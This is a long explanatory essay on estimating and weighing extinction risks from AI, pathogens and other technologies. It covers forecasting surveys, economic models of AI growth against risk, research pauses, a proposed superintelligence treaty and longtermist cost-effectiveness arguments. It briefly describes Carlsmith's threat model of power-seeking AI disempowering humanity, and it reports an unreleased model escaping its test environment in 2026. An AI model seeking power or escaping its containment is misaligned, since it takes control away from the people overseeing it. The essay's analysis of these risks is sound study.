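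The format of an answer can influence it too. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds (such as one in a million) gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about why. Percentages may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, but the version with odds also showed examples of very unlikely events, which may have lowered the estimates. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

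News reports are often unclear about what respondents were asked. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to be catastrophic by 2030. Financial losses of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe in that study. The same article gives the 2022 tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI as nearly 3%, but doesn't mention the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

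### Guesses, models and missing feedback

Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament that feedback on extinction forecasts would be slow. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Someone who considers the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%, because the superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%.

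A model can sometimes take the place of feedback. The limits on natural extinction risk, for example, come from a long record of survival and an explicit equation, so a critic can test the assumptions. For AI, the nearest equivalent is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
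|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5%. Raising each of the first five by a tenth, so that 65% becomes 71.5%, would increase it to about 8%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Dividing the problem into steps shows people where they disagree, but every input is still a guess. Hadshar also lists James Fodor's estimate of 0.0005%, which is 10,000 times lower than Carlsmith's original figure.

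### Should anyone give a number?

Some specialists think such figures do more harm than good. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Khlaaf says that scientific claims, unlike religious ones, have to be open to disproof. Only extinction could show that Hubinger's 10% was too low, and survival would hardly show that it was too high. A number can also gain authority through repetition. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, as saying both that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The estimate is much easier to put in a headline than the caveat. Bethe made a similar complaint about Compton's three in a million.

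The case for putting numbers on these risks is that people have to make decisions anyway. A government that spends nothing on preventing engineered pandemics is acting as if the risk were very small, whether or not it writes down a figure. Words can also hide disagreement, since two people can both call extinction "unlikely" when one means 10% and the other means one in a million. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates are much harder without a common set of probabilities to start from. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's biological forecasts to judge whether faster science is worth its dangers. It treats the forecasts as the best available but warns that they may be wrong.

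Khlaaf's objection is strong against a single percentage with no reasoning behind it, but weaker against a range with stated assumptions, because people can test some of the steps even if they can't test the conclusion. The tournament includes questions about such steps that will have answers in 2030. One asks whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters thought 1% likely and the experts 9%. For APM, hardly anyone has made a careful estimate that others could test or improve.

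## Should any of them be given up or slowed down?

People may badly want a technology that could cause extinction. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes the choice they face. If they use the technology and it works, their lives improve greatly, but if it fails, civilisation could perish. If they do without it, they avoid the danger but lose the benefits.

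### Baum's downside dilemma

Baum thinks that cooling the Earth with reflective particles poses this dilemma because people could not safely stop. The particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within about five to ten years. If a war or pandemic ended the spraying, the warming it had been masking would return quickly, when people were already in trouble. Baum thinks this double catastrophe could even cause extinction. The longer the spraying continues, the more likely such a catastrophe becomes. He cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1% and 1% a year, or between 18% and 87% over 200 years.

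General AI poses the dilemma more directly, since it might solve many of humanity's problems or kill everyone while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Baum exempts space colonisation because he sees large benefits and little added risk, although he thinks refuges on Earth are better value for now. He does not consider that fast craft or launch lasers could be used as weapons, so the exemption seems too generous for interstellar travel, but people would lose little by waiting for it.

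Whether to risk building a general AI depends partly on how bad life would be without it. Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and dying of a disease that the money could cure might reasonably play. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes. A general AI that would remove those dangers, but has a 50% chance of killing everyone, would raise the odds of survival from 40% to 50%. Baum concludes that reducing poverty and environmental damage could make people less tempted to gamble on AI.

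The dilemma is milder if people can give up a dangerous product and keep most of the technology's benefits. This is largely possible with genetic engineering, since doctors can edit blood cells without anyone making a mirror bacterium. It may also be possible with atomically precise manufacturing (APM), because a factory would not need replicators that can survive outside it. AI's benefits are harder to separate from its dangers, because its main promise, the ability to do research in any field, is also a large part of the danger.

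### How much risk would faster growth be worth?

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), supposes that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He admits that he made up the 1%. In his model, people choose how long to run the AI, and if they survive, they keep the level of consumption they have reached.

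They should continue as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. The best time to stop is when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them. They each consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so people should run the AI until *v* reaches 10.

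How long this takes depends on how much people value extra consumption as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries about a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, consumption has to rise by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. With a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so people should not run the AI at all.

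In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk when they first switch the AI on. The table shows the highest risk they should accept.

| Benefit of each doubling of consumption, compared with the one before | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
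| Half | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle row, even unlimited consumption justifies only a 7% risk. On those assumptions, Americans already have six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that consumption could give them, and ordinary growth would provide about half of the remaining seventh.

Longer lives change the result because extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200. Jones also counts a death from disease the same as a death from AI, so a large enough fall in ordinary deaths can make up for a considerable risk of extinction.

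That equal weighting is probably the most doubtful assumption in the model. It treats the death of a tenth of the population as no better than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and according to a correction in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

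### Does slower progress lower the risk?

AI is the only extinction risk in Jones's model. If there are other risks, slowing down could reduce safety as well as wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% risk of extinction each year until better technology makes it safe. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk is about 10%. If technology never makes the world safe, extinction is certain in the end, so faster progress cannot make it more likely.

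Wealth may also reduce the risk. Richer people tend to spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the yearly risk could therefore rise at first and then fall as the world grows richer, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself.

Their argument is about speeding up all technologies together. They give a mathematical example in which a dangerous technology speeds up but the means of controlling it do not, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. The argument is also weaker for "step risks" such as building the first superintelligence. Speed makes no difference if that step is equally dangerous whenever people take it, but it raises the risk if haste makes the step more dangerous. A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), still concludes that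 the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against halting progress in general, but not against slowing AI alone.

### Waiting for a safer superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

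His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Building it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, would increase average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

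Bostrom also considers temporary delay, and how long people should wait while the risk falls. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers would then have the real system to study. Longer delays make sense if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

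The results depend heavily on how many people die during the delay, and a more realistic death rate can reverse them. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about one in 130. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 5%. Launching the system now would give the average person an 80% chance of surviving to benefit. Waiting would lower this to about 74% if one person in 40 died each year, but raise it to about 88% if one in 130 did, or slightly less because people alive today will be older by then.

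The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper on moral grounds. In *Full Speed Ahead*, he reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

### Joy's call to relinquish

In 2000 Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies. People would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and inspectors would check that everyone complied. He cited the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons as one precedent.

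As far as anyone knows, no laboratory stopped work because of Joy's essay. The American government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative the year it was published. The precedent he cited was mixed, since the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret.

Baum pointed out in 2014 that, unlike nuclear weapons, general AI would not need exotic materials, and that people might have to give up much of their computing technology to be sure of preventing it. Developers now train the most capable systems on thousands of specialised chips, so a narrower restriction on those chips might be enough.

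### The pause before Asilomar

The best-known case of scientists stopping their research comes from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. Nobody could enforce the request, but Berg later wrote that everyone observed it.

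The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with safety measures that matched the risk of each experiment. For riskier experiments, they wanted more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside. They still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued detailed rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as scientists gained experience. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

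The pause was fairly easy to follow, because it covered only a few experiments in a field that had not yet become a large industry. The proposed halt on mirror life has similar advantages. But Asilomar doesn't show that scientists can restrain a determined government. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up its secret programme. The research also turned out to be much safer than many had feared, so the pause may not have prevented any disaster.

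### The Collingridge dilemma

The biologists acted early, before companies had invested much in the technique, but they also knew little about its dangers then. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this as a general problem. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee which changes it will need. By the time its harms are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021, decades after scientists had shown that it harmed children.

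Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later. This works for many technologies, but nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. APM is still at the early stage, when a technology is easy to control but poorly understood, while AI is well past that stage. Bostrom's plan to pause once the system exists would give researchers much better knowledge, but the system's owners would have to hold back their most valuable product just when rivals might be about to catch up.

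### The AI pauses of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Some companies did pause in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The company had stopped some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run.

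Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, pointed out that other companies had not formally agreed to do the same. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test such models across the industry.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asked whether this was a safety measure or a "strategic retreat".

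Anthropic then put off pre-training its next model until at least January, Lotz reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei said he would extend the delay if there was too little progress by January. It is too early to know whether the delay will make the next model safer.

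Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale only 11 days before the announcement. A company with that much money can afford a short delay, and expensive safety rules may hurt smaller rivals more. Amodei's proposals for American law would at least let outsiders check what companies claim. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, submit to outside testing, and give independent assessors the same access as employees. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, but these would require an agreed way to measure intelligence.

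OpenAI and Anthropic each paused only part of their work, and their rivals were free to continue. Such pauses can give a company time to fix its systems, but they do little to reduce the risk from its competitors. Amodei says voluntary measures are not enough.

### A treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much longer halt, possibly lasting decades. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause extinction. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Its draft agreement therefore puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that would try to include every country.

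The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. These limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper one. Existing AI applications could continue. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep the excess at a monitored site. If each chip performed 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one.

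Counting chips seems feasible, because few companies make them and training an advanced model takes thousands. But if better algorithms made training three times as efficient every year, a run at the upper limit in five years would achieve as much as one 243 times larger does today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. Checking research is much harder, because a small team with a good idea could be very difficult to find, so they would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

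Rivalry makes this problem worse, since governments might suspect each other of running secret projects and start their own. Bostrom adds that a halt might push the work into military programmes, which have less public oversight, or to less careful countries. He also thinks campaigning for a halt could draw governments' attention to the strategic value of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

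People would also give up medical progress during a halt. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year halt. An aligned superintelligence might save many of them, but nobody knows how soon it would produce cures or how long they would take to reach everyone. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. In the middle row of Jones's table, their judgment is right if AI only makes people richer, but wrong if it also halves the death rate.

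The institutions needed to enforce a halt could themselves be dangerous. The United States and China would initially control the agreement's governing council, and inspectors would need wide powers over companies and researchers. Bostrom fears that this could push the world toward totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarian rule but think it is greater on the present course, in which a few people might control extremely powerful AI.

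It is also unclear how such a halt would end. The biologists at Asilomar could restart most of their work once they had agreed on safeguards, but there is no accepted test for whether a superintelligence would be safe. Bostrom warns that a temporary halt could unintentionally become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the halt, ending it could cause a sudden and dangerous jump in AI's abilities. The draft's limits on research would reduce that danger, but inspectors would find them the hardest part of the agreement to enforce.

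## Should reducing these risks come before other causes?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement names no cause that should get less money. The claim that preventing extinction should come before work on poverty, disease or injustice, which are harming people now, is harder to defend. Some of its defenders count only people alive today, while others also count everyone who might live later.

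### Counting only people alive today

With 8.3 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves about eight million lives in expectation. Nobody could identify the people saved, because the disaster would probably not have happened anyway. But governments already pay for small reductions in risk when they make roads and aircraft safer.

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the American government's method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these give a risk of about 1.85% per decade. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten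 times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then price a package of precautions that includes vaccine research, protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If all of that is treated as arriving after ten years and discounted by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if nobody cared about later generations.

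Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest input is the size of the risk reduction, which they call plausible but do not derive from evidence about the individual measures. The case for the pandemic measures does not depend on that figure. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

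The argument also rests mostly on preventing catastrophes that would leave survivors. To repay its $400 billion cost by preventing extinction alone, the package would have to cut the decade's extinction risk by about 0.034 percentage points. That is about 7% of the decade's risk from AI and pathogens if the 2022 tournament experts' estimates are spread evenly to 2100. It is about two-thirds of the risk if the superforecasters' estimates are used instead, and no package of this kind could be expected to remove that much.

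Spending can pass a cost-benefit test and still do less good than another use of the money. Cutting the risk of a disaster that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. A more optimistic cut of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. A government choosing among safety measures for its own citizens therefore has good reason to fund the package, but a donor who counts only people alive today might do more good by paying for mosquito nets. The cheapest parts of the package could still be about as cost-effective as the nets.

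### Counting future generations

Longtermism is the view that positively affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Much of the argument for it goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

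In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that if people could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose about 100 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of it, so lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth waiting that long.

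Ord also gives reasons that do not depend on counting future lives. In *The Precipice*, he writes that people have inherited knowledge and institutions from about 10,000 generations and would betray a trust by letting them end. He adds that humans may be the only beings in the universe able to understand it or act morally.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, makes the strongest claim. They argue that in today's most important decisions, the options that are close to best overall are also close to best for the far future, and most of their benefit comes then. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Even on their lowest estimate of 100 trillion future people, each $100 spent this way would do as much good as saving 100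 lives.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, show how much depends on counting those people. They assume that $250 billion would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimal international standards for a century and cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons by 1%. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, extinction would cost around 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. The cost of saving one year of life is

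*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *C* is the amount spent, *N* the expected number of extinctions in a century, *L* the years of life lost and *R* the share of the risk removed. With a 2% risk, this is $250 billion divided by 0.02 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01, or 12.5 cents.

They estimated the risk in three ways. The first uses the 2008 conference survey. For the second, they started from the chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The third extrapolates from past terrorism and wars. In the terrorism data, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common, which implies that about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly would lead to extinction.

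| Basis of the risk estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, counting future people fully | Cost with a 5% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Dangerous pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past terrorism and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

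Rich countries typically consider medical treatment worth buying if it costs up to $100,000 per year of healthy life. If future people count fully, every estimate is far below that. If the discount makes distant lives nearly worthless, only the survey-based estimate is far below $100,000, and it rests on the guesses of people at one conference. Extrapolating from attacks that killed a few people to one that kills billions is also highly speculative. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and they recommend paying for more research before spending large sums.

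### Thorstad's objection

The figure of 1.6 million years depends on the assumption that humanity will survive that long if it avoids this one danger. David Thorstad questions such assumptions in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who want to make preventing extinction the top priority also think the risk is very high, and Thorstad argues that a very high risk would weaken the case for that priority.

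His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If people survive this century, they get its value plus the expected value of all later ones, which together come to *v*/*r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but saves a shorter expected future, and these two effects cancel out.

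Comparing cuts of the same absolute size may be fairer, but it makes the problem worse, because someone who thinks the risk is ten times as high should value the same cut a tenth as much. At a constant risk of 20% per century, a cut of one percentage point removes a twentieth of the risk and is worth 0.05 centuries. At 2%, the same cut removes half the risk and is worth half a century.

More optimistic assumptions about the future add little to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays high. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk this century to 18% is worth 4.5 centuries. Without growth, making the same cut in every future century is worth just over half a century.

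*The Paradox of Doom (2025)* reaches a related result in economics, that people who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the distant future, including in preventing extinction. The paper offers this as an explanation for why societies spend so little on prevention. Some people may reason this way, but it seems at least as likely that spending is low because people think the risk is small or hope other countries will pay.

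Prevention is still worth a good deal in Thorstad's model. At a constant 20% risk, a cut of one percentage point is worth five years of life for the whole world, or about 40 billion life-years. Counting only people alive now, with perhaps 40 years left each, the same cut is worth about 3.3 billion. Including future generations therefore still makes the case for prevention about 12 times as strong, even in a very dangerous world, but that multiplier is too small to make prevention outweigh everything else. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, replacing 1.6 million years with the four centuries that a 20% risk allows raises the lowest cost estimate from 12.5 cents to about $300 and the highest from $1,600 to about $4 million.

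### Will the danger pass?

Reducing extinction risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds about 100 expected centuries, 2,000 times as much as the same cut would add if the risk stayed at 20% in every century.

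The table applies Thorstad's formula to a cut in risk of one percentage point this century. Its entries are in centuries of human life and are calculated using a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes.

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 centuries | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| 5 centuries | 0.4 | 4 | 41 |
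| 10 centuries | 0.2 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 20 centuries | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 50 centuries | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The case for putting these risks first requires the danger to be short and followed by great safety. Thorstad gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

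The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the danger came from gaining power faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that neither explains why humanity would become wiser quickly, or why that would reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people might take extinction up to 20 times as seriously if it cared equally about everyone. But reducing the risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold cut, so even if that extra concern cut the risk 20-fold, it is hard to see where the remaining 100-fold cut would come from.

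Before his work with Trammell, Aschenbrenner had already argued that growing wealth would eventually reduce the risk, because people would spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but objects that Aschenbrenner's original model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology, such as methods for deflecting asteroids, can also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model includes technological solutions as well as growing wealth, which partly answers the objection about consumption. But it describes what a sensible planner would pay for, while actual spending depends on about 200 governments, each of which would prefer that the others pay.

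Settling space is another proposed way out, but it would probably come too late and protect too little against AI.

The most promising argument may be that much of the present danger comes from building the first superintelligence, and would end once people had done that safely. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with more than half of it from AI. But removing the AI risk alone would still leave about 7% per century. If that continued, cutting the risk by one percentage point now would add only about 14 years to humanity's expected future. The argument therefore works only if something also controls pathogens, weapons and technologies nobody has invented yet.

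An aligned superintelligence might keep the risk of extinction very low, for example by detecting dangerous projects everywhere. Thorstad leaves this possibility out as too large a subject for his paper, and Rendall thinks the omission "puts a big asterisk" on Thorstad's conclusion. Rendall seems right, since many of those who think the danger will soon pass expect AI to end it. However, a system powerful enough to keep the risk at 0.01% for thousands of centuries could also keep a bad government in place for as long, and humanity might then survive but have a poor future.

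Defenders also reply that the hypothesis does not have to be likely. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the best case in the table, and otherwise expects 20% risk forever, should value a one-percentage-point reduction in risk at about one century, 20 times the constant-risk figure. In an online discussion, Thorstad granted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis makes prevention astronomically valuable on many assumptions. With the table's figures, that chance would add only 0.0001 centuries, so prevention would be astronomically valuable only if the future were much safer or much larger than the table assumes. Thorstad answers that no single objection has to defeat longtermism, because several considerations can each lower the estimated value by orders of magnitude.

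### Small chances of enormous gains

If a large enough future is at stake, almost any chance of saving it outweighs a certain benefit now. Bostrom has suggested that the future could contain 10<sup>52</sup> lives. One chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of saving them would then be worth a trillion lives in expectation. Many people think something is wrong with a calculation that implies they should let a child die for such a chance.

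*Exceeding Expectations (2018)* offers a way to limit this without rejecting every long shot. It relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that even people who reject expected-value calculations usually accept. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. A long shot normally cannot dominate a sure gain, because it will probably achieve nothing.

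That changes when people are very unsure how much value the universe contains regardless of what they choose. If their uncertainty covers a range about a billion times as large as the sure gain, the sure gain raises the chance of reaching any given total by at most about one in a billion. A long shot with a better chance than that, and a large enough prize, can raise the chance of reaching every total by more. The paper puts the threshold at no more than about one in a billion, and raising the prize to 10<sup>52</sup> lives hardly changes it.

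The precautions Shulman and Thornley recommend are far from this limit, since cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points gives a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The case for individual donations is less clear, because on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a gift of less than about $100,000 has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference. But people give as part of larger efforts, and it would be odd if a thousand donors together had a good reason to act that none of them had alone.

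### People who might never exist

Many people think there is nothing wrong with not having children, even if the children would have been happy. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot miss anything, so on this view extinction is bad because it causes death and suffering and ruins plans that depend on others continuing them. Anyone who holds this view can still accept the argument for preventing extinction to protect people alive today, but not the argument that the number of possible future people makes preventing it more important.

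Parfit pointed out a problem for person-affecting views. Suppose a government uses up resources, making life much worse in 200 years. Its policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living then would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has harmed none of them, yet it seems wrong. Most people also think it would be wrong to create someone who would only suffer. Defenders of person-affecting views have to explain why future misery counts against creating someone while future happiness does not count in favour. Some accept that difference as a basic moral fact.

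Someone might instead care about average well-being, in which case a larger population is not better in itself. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that such views can still support preventing extinction. If *N* beings with average well-being *a* exist whatever people do, adding *n* lives with well-being *w* changes the average by

*n*(*w* − *a*) / (*N* + *n*)

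When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is almost proportional to *n*(*w* − *a*), so each extra life that is better than average adds nearly the same amount, and a large future again matters a lot. Enormous numbers of animals have lived over hundreds of millions of years, which could make *N* very large. The result then depends on whether animals count and how well their lives go, so this argument doesn't apply for people who care only about the average for humans.

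### Surviving or flourishing

The longtermist argument also assumes that the future would be good. It could instead contain lasting dictatorships, far more factory farming, or digital minds that suffer. If a good future and an equally bad one were equally likely, survival would have no expected value beyond its benefit to people alive now. If the good future had a 60% chance and the bad one 40%, the expected value from future lives would be a fifth of what it would be if the good future were certain. Some longtermists therefore work mainly on preventing future suffering.

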